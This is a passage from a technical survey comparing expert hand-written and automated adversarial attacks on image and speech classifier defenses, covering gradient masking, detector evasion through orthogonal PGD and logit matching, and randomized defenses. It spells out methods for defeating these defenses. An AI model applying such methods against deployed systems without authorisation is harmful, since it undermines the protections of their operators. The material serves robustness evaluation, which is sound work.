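If a layer hides the gradient without making the network any harder to fool, an attacker can delete the layer and use PGD. This takes much less computation than estimating the gradient from many queries.

A³ reduced the accuracy of the JEM classifier with JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid to 5.24%, compared with 15.27% for AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues attribute the 10-point gain mainly to removing the reverse sigmoid. With that layer in place, 50 iterations of APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 84.0%, even with the best of the three stand-ins for the JPEG step.

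AutoAttack's better losses and more varied attacks therefore closed most of the gap with the layers in place, and removing the layers closed the rest. On the adversarially trained network with the same two layers, A³ undid their effect without removing either, using the identity as a stand-in for the JPEG step.

Some layers can't simply be removed. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of bits. With ten levels, a value of 0.37 becomes three ones followed by seven zeros. The bits change only when the value crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The network behind the encoding takes bits as input, so the attacker can't feed it pixel values directly and has to approximate the encoding. A³ chose two convolutional layers as the approximation, and they worked much better than the identity on this defense.

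In the final comparison, however, A³ reduced this defense's robust accuracy to 1.96%, and AutoAttack with BPDA reduced it to 2.29%. The fixed ensemble does nearly as well as the search once someone has supplied a way to get gradients through the encoding, which AutoAttack lacks on its own. Automation helps here because A³ finds and tests a differentiable stand-in for the encoding without being told that the encoding is the problem.

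### Breaks that began with the source code

Some defenses hide their gradients by accident, and an expert who reads the code may notice what the designers did not. Error Correcting Codes is an example. It combines networks that each solve a different two-way task, and its designers claimed 57% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code applied the function

$$g(y) = \log(\exp(y))$$

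to the model's output. Mathematically this returns $y$ and does nothing. In single precision, however, a wrong class with a score of −110 has an exponential that rounds to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which does no harm to the prediction, because the class was losing anyway. On the backward pass the computer has to multiply zero by one divided by zero, and the gradient is undefined.

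Removing the unstable operations broke the defense. With further changes to the loss and the restarts, Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to under 5%.

A³'s layer removal could probably have found this, since the logarithm and the exponential both leave the dimensions of their input unchanged. The search would only need to test whether APGD improves without the pair. But if the code treats the two functions as separate operations and the search tries them one at a time, removing only the exponential leaves the logarithm of a possibly negative score, which is worse than before. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the candidate layers for removal were all deliberate defenses, such as JPEG compression and random rotation.

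EMPIR classifies inputs by a vote among three networks. A count of votes changes only in whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues reduced EMPIR to 1.5% accuracy by attacking the average of the three networks instead, an obvious replacement to an expert because averaging is the natural smooth version of a vote. EMPIR is harder for A³, which can't remove the vote because the vote's input (three sets of scores) and output (one result) differ in size. A³ might be able to replace the vote with a learned approximation. A 1×1 convolution computes a weighted sum across channels, so it could come close to the experts' average if the code happened to stack the three networks' outputs as channels. Nobody appears to have tried this.

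Sabre, a defense from 2024, filters noise out of an image before classifying it. In *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2024) saw signs of gradient masking in Sabre's published results and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The designers then added a new component, but it contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below that of an undefended baseline. After another revision, Carlini commented out one line during the attack and again reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

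A³ might have managed the last of these three breaks, since its layer removal can delete a line during the attack if the line is an operation it can isolate. The first two breaks required correcting faulty code. A tool that attacks a model through its designers' code inherits any mistakes in that code, and A³ can correct them only if the correction happens to match one of its stand-ins.

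## Defenses that detect and reject suspicious inputs

A classifier without a detector labels every image, so an attacker only needs to cause a wrong label. A defense with a detector can also reject an image. If it rejects the misclassified image, the attack fails, even if every gradient in the model was correct. The attacker therefore needs an image that fools the classifier and passes the detector, all within one perturbation budget.

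### Two goals and one budget

PGD optimizes for misclassification and enforces the perturbation budget after each step. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that this is not enough when the defense has a detector. The input must then also pass the detector, a condition too complicated to enforce after each step, and PGD can optimize for only one such condition.

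Attackers have usually combined the two goals in a weighted sum, but this can use too much of the perturbation budget on one of them, as Carlini found with the honeypot defense. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. They add that tuning the weight may not help, because a weight that works at the start of an attack may be wrong by the end.

Like Carlini, they pursue one goal at a time. But a step toward one goal can undo the last step toward the other. Before raising the classification loss $L$, their stronger attack therefore removes the part of the gradient that would change the detector's suspicion score $g$:

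$$u = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g .$$

For example, if $\nabla L = (3, 4)$ and $\nabla g = (0, 1)$, the step follows $(3, 0)$. This raises the loss more slowly but leaves the suspicion roughly unchanged. Similarly, steps that lower $g$ drop the component along $\nabla L$, which leaves the loss roughly unchanged.

This attack reduced four detector defenses to 0% accuracy. The honeypot designers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded when the detector rejected 5% of ordinary images, but Bryniarski and colleagues reached 100% at the same budget. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient helped most when the detector rejected half of ordinary images. In that setting, the attack succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 50.5% when it only alternated between the goals.

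### Robust accuracy when the model can refuse

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, extended robust accuracy to models that reject images, and Yao and colleagues used the same measure for A³. Let $a(x)$ be 1 if the detector accepts an image and 0 if it rejects it, and let $w(x)$ be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. For original images $x_n$ and attacked images $x'_n$, the robust test error is

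$$\mathrm{RErr} = \frac{\sum_n \max\{w(x_n)\,a(x_n),\; w(x'_n)\,a(x'_n)\}}{\sum_n \max\{a(x_n),\; a(x'_n)\}},$$

and robust accuracy is 1 − RErr. Suppose an attacker tries 100 images:

- The detector accepts 90 originals that the classifier labels correctly. The attack turns 30 of them into misclassified images that pass the detector, and another 15 into misclassified images that the detector rejects. Only the 30 count as errors.
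- The detector accepts 4 originals that the classifier gets wrong. They count as errors without any attack.
- The detector rejects the last 6 originals. The attack turns 2 of them into misclassified images that pass, so these 2 count as errors. The other 4 drop out of the calculation.

The error is (30 + 4 + 2)/(90 + 4 + 2) = 36/96 = 37.5%, and robust accuracy is 62.5%.

This figure is not strictly an upper bound on the true value, because the denominator also depends on the attack. Suppose one of the 4 images that dropped out has an altered version that the detector accepts and the classifier always labels correctly. An exact calculation would then divide by 97 and give a slightly higher robust accuracy of 62.9%. The effect is small if the detector rejects few original images.

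### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training: the search beats the designers

Stutz and colleagues trained a network to become less confident as an image moves away from its original. Ordinary adversarial training asks for the correct label on every altered image. Their method asks for a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all classes, and for a change $\delta$ within the budget it gives the correct label the weight

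$$\left(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10} .$$

The weight is 35% for a change that uses one tenth of the budget and 0.1% for one that uses half. The finished model rejects any image whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. The designers set this threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly. Nearly all the protection comes from these rejections. In one of the designers' tests on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 37.0% with the threshold and 5.0% without it.

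An attack that only minimizes the correct class's probability produces images that the model rejects. The designers therefore maximized the highest probability of any wrong class, $\max_{k \ne y} p_k$. This was hard to optimize because the model's output is almost flat near the edge of the budget, so they had to take many steps and undo every step that failed to improve the objective. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, robust accuracy was 95.0% after 200 steps from the original image and 77.2% after 1,000. When the attack started from a random point, robust accuracy was still 94.8% after 2,000 steps.

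On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03, the designers and the two tools obtained these results:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 77.64% |
| A³, three attacks | 39.54% |
| Designers' gradient attack | 36.9% |
| Designers' full set of attacks | 31.6% |
| A³, eight attacks | 26.87% |

AutoAttack's figure is more than double the one the designers themselves had reported, and higher than the 73.71% of the network that led the leaderboard in April 2026. None of AutoAttack's attacks is designed to cause a confident mistake.

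The third attack that A³ chose was APGD with a hinge loss on probabilities, $\max_{k \ne y} p_k - p_y$. This is the designers' objective with the correct class's probability subtracted. Whether the loss uses probabilities or logits makes a large difference, as two possible altered images show:

| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Hinge loss on logits | Hinge loss on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
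| Unsure mistake | 0.001 | 0.15 | 5.0 | 0.149 |
| Confident mistake | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it can be large even when both probabilities are small. On SVHN the threshold was about 0.6, which would reject the first image and accept the second. Only the loss on probabilities ranks the second image higher. A³ selected this loss because rejected images don't count toward its score, so losses that produced low-confidence mistakes scored badly.

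But the resemblance doesn't explain the whole result. The first two attacks A³ chose were Square Attacks with the DLR loss on logits, and that loss doesn't reward confidence in the same way. Square Attack needs no gradient, so the flat output probably hindered it less.

A³ needed eight attacks to beat the designers, and with its usual three it did worse than their gradient attack alone. The longer sequence probably helped because different attacks break different images on this defense. In the designers' own tests on SVHN, their best single run left 76.4% robust accuracy, while their seven attacks with all restarts together left 60.9%. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the same combination lowered robust accuracy by only about 4 points more than the best run did.

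The designers used 1,000 test images, so their 31.6% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A³'s lead of 4.7 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But the hand-crafted attacks came from the people proposing the defense, whereas those in Tramèr and colleagues' study came from outsiders trying to break defenses. A³ also took 659 minutes to search and 205 minutes to attack, compared with 101 minutes for AutoAttack.

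### Turning a Weakness into a Strength: the expert backs away from confidence

This detector relies on ordinary images tolerating random noise but still being easy to turn into adversarial examples. It first adds noise to the image and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much, which tends to catch barely misclassified images. It then attacks the image and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps, which indicates that the image is unusually far from a decision boundary. This second test tends to catch images that are misclassified with very high confidence.

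Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimizer could satisfy all four terms of the designers' own attack at once, and didn't write a combined loss. They ran 100 steps of PGD to get a confidently misclassified image $x'$, and then searched the straight line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1 - \alpha)\,x .$$

At first they tried 1,000 values of α. This took several minutes per image, because each check runs the detector's internal attack, and it sometimes missed a solution with α below 0.0001. They then switched to a binary search:

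1. Take the midpoint of the current interval, starting with α between 0 and 1, and run both of the detector's tests.
2. If the image tolerates noise but is too far from the boundary, move toward the original.
3. If it is close enough to the boundary but doesn't tolerate noise, move back toward $x'$.
4. If it passes both tests, stop. If it fails both, make a new $x'$ and start again.

Each round halves the interval, so 14 rounds are enough to reach an α below 0.0001. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without a single detection.

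The tools came close to this, with 6.25% for AutoAttack and 3.07% for A³, possibly at a smaller budget. A³'s first choice was plain PGD with the L1 loss on probabilities, which is normally a weak attack. Yao and colleagues explain that this weakness helped the attack pass the second test because it didn't make the classifier overconfident. The expert's attack produces the same kind of image by starting with too much confidence and reducing it until the detector accepts the image. A³ can't make this correction for each image, so it relies on finding an attack that happens to stop at a confidence level the detector accepts. None of its three attacks did so on the remaining 3% of images.

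### Copying an ordinary image

The Odds Are Odd uses a similar noise test, but compares logits. Let $c$ be the class that the model predicts and $i$ any other class. The detector measures how much of $c$'s lead over $i$ disappears when it adds noise δ:

$$\big(z_c(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_c(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\big] .$$

For example, an ordinary image's lead might fall from 5 to 4.5 under noise, a loss of 0.5. PGD might produce an image whose lead falls from 30 to 10, a loss of 20. An attack that looks for the smallest change might produce an image whose lead of 0.1 becomes a deficit of 4, a loss of 4.1. The detector catches both adversarial images, although one is too confident and the other not confident enough.

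Tramèr and colleagues therefore aimed for an ordinary level of confidence. They picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimize

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

The attack used logit matching, the simplest form of feature matching, in which an attacker copies a network's internal response to an ordinary image. If the logits match, so does everything a detector computes from them. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed.

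The detector still caught some images because it also checks the logits after adding noise. When Tramèr and colleagues used EOT to average the matching loss over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%. The designers had also used EOT, but with the ordinary PGD loss. This made the images robust to noise but did not prevent excessive confidence, so averaging helped only after the objective had changed.

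For each class, Generative Classifiers draws ten random internal codes for the image, reconstructs the image and its label from each code, and combines four scores. A detector then rejects images whose class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four scores, the cross-entropy of the reconstructed label, differed much between classes. Attacking that score alone reduced accuracy below 5%, and the detector caught only 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

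To evade the detector as well, the attackers first tried to minimize its statistic directly, but this was slow and unsuccessful. Then they noticed that the CIFAR-10 model takes features from VGG, a standard image network, as input instead of pixels. They changed each image to match the VGG features of an ordinary image from another class. This succeeded on every image, and they could ignore the complicated parts of the defense that come after VGG.

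A³ has a logit-matching loss too, but in Yao and colleagues' tests on 24 defenses it appears only once among the chosen attacks, as the second of three against a detector from 2017. To repeat the experts' results, someone would still have to supply two things:

- **The noise.** A³ turns off EOT for networks without random components. In The Odds Are Odd, the randomness belongs to the detector, so a person would have to build the same noise into the model that A³ attacks.
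- **The place to match.** A³ can match logits or probabilities, but not the features of an inner layer. Yao and colleagues mention inner features as a possible extension.

Even without the noise, A³ could probably get most images past The Odds Are Odd, since the experts' first attack evaded it 83% to 90% of the time. Logit matching may work less well on adversarially trained classifiers, because it is hard to make them give an image the logits of another class.

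### Writing the detector into the loss

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training uses one detector for each class, trained to reject adversarial images that imitate that class. In the "integrated" version, an ordinary classifier picks a class and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. In the "generative" version, the model picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

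Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to survive. Its networks showed no sign of gradient masking, and the designers had written a sensible adaptive attack. But against the integrated version, the designers' loss was built to fool the classifier and then raise the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier outputs "cat", raising the dog detector's score doesn't help the attack. The loss for the generative version had a similar flaw, because it can rise when every detector's score rises equally, which leaves the model's answer unchanged.

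The experts fixed a target class $t$ from the start. For the integrated version, let $m_t$ be the margin by which the classifier favors $t$ over every other class, and $h_t$ the score of $t$'s detector. They maximized

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x') < \kappa, \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where κ is a small safety margin. Once the classifier says $t$, all further effort goes into the one detector that matters. They ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes. With the detector rejecting 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and, with a similar loss, from 55% to 37% for the generative one. Twice as many steps and ten restarts gained only about 1 more point, so these figures may be close to the true values.

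A³ might do better on the generative version than on the integrated one, though nobody seems to have tested this. The detector scores in the generative version are the model's logits, so A³'s targeted losses already act on them, while the detectors in the integrated version are separate networks that A³'s losses don't include.

Temporal Dependency protects a speech recognizer. It transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and rejects the recording if the result differs too much from the beginning of the full transcript. The attacker wants the recognizer to output a chosen phrase $t$, so Tramèr and colleagues minimized

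$$L(f(x'), t) + L(f(x'_{\text{pre}}), t_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is the beginning of the recording and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the matching beginning of the phrase. If the phrase is "open the door" and the recognizer currently hears six characters in the first part, $t_{\text{pre}}$ is "open t". Using the beginning of the current full transcript instead would set the two terms against each other, because that transcript is still wrong. The detector chooses the cutoff at random, so they attacked cutoffs at 25%, 50% and 75% together.

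Every attack succeeded, with a median change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended recognizer. The designers had tried almost the same loss and failed on some recordings even with no limit on the change, which suggests a mistake in their implementation. A plain sum worked here partly because the attack tightened its limit only after meeting both goals, so there was little benefit in trading one against the other.

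### What the search is missing

A³ uses the detector only to select attacks, which Yao and colleagues call a "zero knowledge detector model". Selection alone can be very effective. Stutz and colleagues attacked two older detectors with PGD on cross-entropy and on confidence, and kept the least suspicious result for each image. Neither objective used the detector's statistics, but the attacks left robust accuracies of only 1.0% and 5.9%.

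The missing step is to turn what the detector measures into a direction for the attack, and the experts needed different amounts of information to do this. The binary search used only the outcomes of the detector's two tests. It would be easy to add to A³, though the tool would need the result of each test instead of one final verdict. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack needs a suspicion score with a usable gradient, and they suggested that the attack might help automated tools evaluate detectors. Feature matching needs no output from the detector, but someone has to work out which features the detector depends on. This is harder to automate because people often find those features by reading how the defense works.

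No tool from 2025 or 2026 seems to search for attacks that take a detector into account, and designers still write these attacks by hand. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The paper's first attack uses PGD, with BPDA for the parts that block gradients, and tries three weights for the detector's term. The detector's own robust accuracy fell to between 20.7% and 23.4% when it rejected 5% of ordinary images. The paper's second attack is gradient-free and uses only the classifier's output, so, like A³, it doesn't take the detector into account.

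*USAD* (2026) tests a detector that compares a whole set of images with ordinary ones. Its attack adds up the classification losses of all the images and subtracts one detection statistic for the set. The sum has no adjustable weight, so the balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector depends on the number of images in the set. Bryniarski and colleagues warned about this kind of sum, and high accuracy against it would be weak evidence of robustness. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes the Bryniarski attack as an alternative and trains detectors on adversarial images, so designers who want a harder test can use that attack.

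A language-model agent could in principle write the missing loss itself, since the agents that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 received each defense's paper and code. Carlini and colleagues list detection as one of the three common approaches to defense, but it is unclear how well agents attack defenses that use it.

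## Randomized defenses

A randomized defense makes the model's answer to the same image vary, for example by rotating each image by a random angle or dropping random pixels before classification. An altered image can then fool the model on one attempt and fail on the next. Adversarial examples are therefore harder to find, and it is less clear what counts as a successful attack.

### How randomness weakens an attack

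PGD in its usual $\ell_\infty$ form uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, so noise weakens the attack when it is large enough to flip signs. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel is normally distributed across random draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then gives the correct sign only 63% of the time. EOT averages the gradients of $n$ draws, which divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. The sign is correct 93% of the time with the 20 draws that AutoAttack uses, and 98% with 40.

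Query-based attacks have a different problem. On a randomized model, Square Attack may keep a useless change because a lucky draw made it look good. It then compares later changes with that lucky score and may reject some that would have helped. Although Square Attack did best on k-Winners-Take-All, it is weak on randomized models, even with AutoAttack's averaging over forward passes. On an ensemble of five randomized networks, Croce and Hein measured 82.39% accuracy without an attack, 78.61% under Square Attack and 48.81% under APGD with cross-entropy.

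Randomized defenses also change which loss works best. Cross-entropy beat the untargeted DLR loss in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomized models, although it had failed badly on several deterministic ones. They point out that raising the cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. This helps against a randomized model, where the next random draw could reverse a narrow misclassification.

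### Counting successes when the answer varies

Suppose an altered image fools the model on 60% of random draws. An evaluator who averages over draws counts it as 60% of a success. One who classifies it ten times and accepts any mistake counts it as a success with probability $1 - 0.4^{10}$, or 99.99%. A defense can also classify the image many times and return the most common answer. If the mistakes are all the same wrong class, the defense returns that class almost every time.

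| Share of draws fooled | Average over draws | Any of ten tries | Majority vote over 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | About 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 99.4% | About 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 99.99% | About 100% |

The "any of ten" rule also counts the model's own mistakes as successful attacks. An unaltered image that the model misclassifies on 10% of draws would count as broken 65% of the time. Croce and Hein average over draws, as do Yao and colleagues. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) take a majority vote over 500 draws in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*.

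*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for scoring the averaged model,

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[f(T(x))\big],$$

where $T$ is the random transformation and $f$ gives the class scores. $F$ is deterministic even though $T$ is not. An attacker should therefore average enough draws to approximate $F$ well before declaring success. Earlier evaluations had used a single draw, or as many as the attack used for EOT, typically 10 to 30.

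Evaluating a randomized defense on its averaged scores is fair if the deployed model also averages them. If the model answers from a single draw, an attacker can submit the same image again. For example, a deterministic model and a randomized model might both have 50% robust accuracy under the averaging rule. The deterministic model always resists on half of the images, but the randomized one might have a 50% chance of failing on every image, in which case ten tries break 99.9% of them. Randomness can thus help a persistent attacker, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*.

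Luck also affects which result a tool keeps when it combines several attacks. For each image, Croce and Hein classified every attack's result five times and kept the one that fooled the model most often. If two altered images each fool the model on half of all random draws, the better of the two in five runs will appear to succeed 62% of the time on average. An evaluator can avoid this error by scoring the chosen image on new draws, but Croce and Hein's description doesn't make clear whether they did.

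A³ has the opposite problem because it stops at the first image that fools the model. If the first attack's image fools only 30% of draws but happens to succeed when A³ checks it, the tool never tries the second attack on the same original image, even if that attack would have found one that fools 90%. A³ reports the attack's result accurately, but the attack is weaker than it could be.

### ME-Net

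ME-Net treats an image as a matrix, drops each entry with a fixed probability and estimates the missing values from the rest. Its designers hoped this would destroy the fine structure of an adversarial change while preserving the picture. They trained the classifier on many reconstructions of each image. At test time, the model classifies a single random reconstruction.

Tramèr and colleagues chose ME-Net because experts had already broken similar defenses, yet its designers had evaluated it fairly thoroughly and found it sound. The designers' main attack was PGD with BPDA, which approximated all of the preprocessing with the identity function. They restarted the attack several times, but each step used the gradient from only one mask, and restarts don't make individual gradients less noisy. They also tried score-based and decision-based attacks, which do poorly on randomized models. Their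 two adaptive attacks did worse than PGD with BPDA, which suggests they were the wrong adaptations.

The experts reproduced the attack with 200 steps, then averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step. They tested two models from the designers. Both models reconstruct images using universal singular value thresholding, which discards the weaker patterns in the matrix.

| Attack at 8/255 | Standard training | Adversarial training |
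|---|---|---|
| Designers' reported figure | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Expert, BPDA only | 35% | 50% |
| Expert, BPDA and 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |
| AutoAttack, cross-entropy attack alone | 21.5% | 30.1% |
| AutoAttack, combined | 18.2% | 26.3% |

Adversarial training without ME-Net achieves over 40% on the same architecture, compared with 32% when the two are combined. The combination probably does worse because the attack used during training was too weak, as with k-Winners-Take-All.

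Tramèr and colleagues then investigated why the standard model still kept 15% accuracy. They found that the reconstruction's output was nearly identical to the masked image, which cast doubt on BPDA's assumption that the preprocessing returns something close to the original. But when they computed gradients through the mask and used BPDA only for the reconstruction, the attack got slightly worse. They then attacked the classifier without the preprocessing and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked images had evidently made the network a little robust, so a better attack on the complete defense probably had little left to gain. The same attack left 13% accuracy on a model trained with nuclear-norm minimization, another reconstruction method. They did not test an adversarially trained version of that model, which would have taken about ten CPU-years to train.

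#### Who did better on ME-Net

On these figures, the expert's attack does better than AutoAttack by about 3 points on the standard model, but AutoAttack does better by almost 6 on the adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues told their reviewers that AutoAttack had done worse on ME-Net, but this was true only of the standard model.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because the two groups may have attacked different networks. Both obtained their models from the designers, but Croce and Hein label theirs only "pure" and "with AT" (adversarial training) and don't specify the reconstruction method.

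The expert also used more computation, with 200 × 40 = 8,000 gradients per image compared with 100 × 20 = 2,000 for each of AutoAttack's APGD runs. On the standard model, the expert's attack lowered accuracy by 6.5 points more than AutoAttack's best single attack. It lowered accuracy by 1.9 points less on the adversarially trained model, a difference not much larger than the standard error of about 1.5 points for 1,000 images. Most of AutoAttack's lead on that model comes from combining two attacks, and some of that gain may come from the selection effect described above.

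Neither the expert nor the tool therefore did clearly better against ME-Net. Averaging the gradients lowered the expert's figures by 20 and 18 points, far more than any remaining difference between expert and tool. AutoAttack's randomized version averages gradients by default, but someone still has to add BPDA for the reconstruction step.

### Mixup Inference

Mixup Inference blends the input $x$ with $K$ random images $s_k$ and averages the logits:

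$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z\big(0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k\big).$$

In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, $K = 15$ and the other images come from classes other than the one the model predicts for $x$. Blending shrinks any adversarial change to 60% of its size. The designers also hoped that moving so far from the original image would make the change ineffective.

Their strongest underlying network kept 42.5% accuracy under attack without the defense. With the defense, they measured 63.4% accuracy when the attacker ignored the blending and roughly 57% when the attacker accounted for it. The two kinds of attack gave similar results on adversarially trained models such as this one. Tramèr and colleagues considered this a warning sign, since an attack that accounts for the defense should succeed much more often.

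The cause was that the code did not implement the attack described in the paper's appendix. The described attack averages gradients over several blends, but the code ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If one run raises a pixel value by 8 steps and another lowers it by 8, the average leaves it unchanged. The code combined the results of attacks that may all have failed, instead of using the averaged gradients to set the attack's direction.

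Tramèr and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD, computing the gradient through the complete blending process with 15 fresh images each time. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, 1.4 points above the network without the defense. They needed no further EOT because the model already averages its logits, and they skipped additional restarts because the defense is slow.

An automated attack would probably come close to this, though nobody seems to have published such a test. Blending is differentiable, so any tool that attacks the full model gets useful gradients without BPDA. The designers made a mistake in writing their attack that a standard tool would have avoided.

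### Where the search improves on AutoAttack

Yao and colleagues tested A³ on a 2018 defense that randomly transforms its input and on two networks to which they had added random rotation. The table also includes an ensemble based on the same method as the five randomized networks above.

| Defense | Budget | AutoAttack | A³ | Attack time, AutoAttack | Attack time, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% | 19 min | 17 min |
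| Rotation, adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 min | 462 min |
| Rotation, JEM | 8/255 | 22.29% | 13.45% | 114 min | 374 min |
| Randomized ensemble | 8/255 | 50.84% | 50.81% | 734 min | 372 min |

A³'s attacks ran about twice as long as AutoAttack's on one of the two models with rotation and about three times as long on the other. Yao and colleagues attribute the gains partly to these more computationally intensive settings and partly to a wider choice of attacks and losses. A³ could have removed the rotation layer from its surrogate but kept it both times, probably because a change designed for an upright image often fails once the model rotates the image.

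Rotation also lowered the robustness of the adversarially trained network, which had kept 60.04% accuracy under AutoAttack without it. JEM appeared to benefit, with its accuracy under AutoAttack rising from 5.15% to 22.29%, but A³ removed about half of that gain. No expert seems to have attacked rotation combined with either model, so it is unclear how much of JEM's remaining gain would remain after such an attack.

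The result on random input transformations is better evidence for automated search, because the attack A³ found took slightly less time than AutoAttack. Its first two steps were APGD attacks with a hinge loss on probabilities, which AutoAttack doesn't include. Three separate searches reduced accuracy to between 12.14% and 12.74%, so the 10-point improvement over AutoAttack does not come from one lucky run. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced an ImageNet version of this defense to 0% accuracy with a hand-crafted attack, though they used a different perturbation budget and norm.

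In a smaller experiment on the same defense, PGD left 14.5% accuracy with a public library's default settings and 8.4% with tuned settings. The second figure is lower than the full search's result, which is surprising because a broader search should not do worse than one of its components. Two possible explanations are that the smaller experiment scored each image on fewer draws and that A³ keeps the first image that succeeds.

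A³ did no better than AutoAttack on the randomized ensemble in Yao and colleagues' tests. Croce and Hein, also using AutoAttack, measured a robust accuracy of 45.56%, 5 points below both of Yao and colleagues' figures. Croce and Hein tested the designers' own network, and Yao and colleagues may have used a different one. Yao and colleagues also don't discuss this model with their randomized defenses. If they treated it as deterministic, they would have run both attacks without EOT, which would explain why their two results agreed and why both attacks were less effective than in Croce and Hein's test.

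### Plain PGD with smaller steps

Gao and colleagues questioned whether attackers need EOT. They first tested a defense that rotates each image by a random angle within ±90 degrees, and gave every attack 50 gradient computations per image. On 1,000 ImageNet images, ten steps with five draws each and 50 steps with one draw each both succeeded 100% of the time. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, both succeeded 99.0% of the time.

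They then returned to five defenses that experts had broken with averaged gradients. They reran the experts' code with one draw per step, changing only the number and size of the steps:

| Defense | Expert's steps × draws | Success | Steps with one draw | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random removal of activations | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
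| The Odds Are Odd | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can average out a defense's randomness over many steps because each step uses a fresh random draw. If the steps are small, the gradient's average direction changes little from one to the next, so the noise largely cancels out and the total movement roughly follows that direction. Ten small steps with one draw each can therefore have much the same effect as one large step that averages ten draws.

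k-Winners-Take-All is not random, but the experts had averaged over randomly perturbed copies of the image to smooth out its jumps. The 1,000 copies per step in the table are a simplification. According to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the experts' code used 100 copies at first, 1,000 from the 20th step and 20,000 from the 40th. Gao and colleagues' attack needed only 40,000 gradients in total, though in far more steps than A³'s pool allows.

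Averaging over random draws helps when the defense is random enough. Randomized smoothing, originally meant to prove robustness, adds normally distributed noise to the image. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, targeted attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps that each averaged ten draws, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps that each used one draw. At half that noise level, PGD with one draw per step did well if it ran for enough steps.

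For most of these defenses, an attacker mainly has to choose suitable steps. A³ searches over both step sizes and the number of draws, so it could find the settings that work against random rescaling and the removal of activations.

### Why the added robustness tends to disappear

Random transformations usually lower accuracy on ordinary images, so designers retrain the network on transformed images to recover it. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection, because if the model gives the same answer whatever the random transformation is, the transformation no longer hinders an attacker.

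In an illustrative example, each input is a single number. One class has an average of +1 and the other −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier classifies each input by its sign, and the attacker may shift the input by up to ε = 1. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Robust accuracy |
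|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Decision threshold adjusted to the new inputs | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which covers only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. By that measure, adding the random number improves robustness, adjusting the threshold reverses part of the gain, and voting removes the rest. The last column, the product of the two before it, covers all inputs. It stays constant at this budget, so the entire apparent gain comes from mistakes that the defense makes without any attack.

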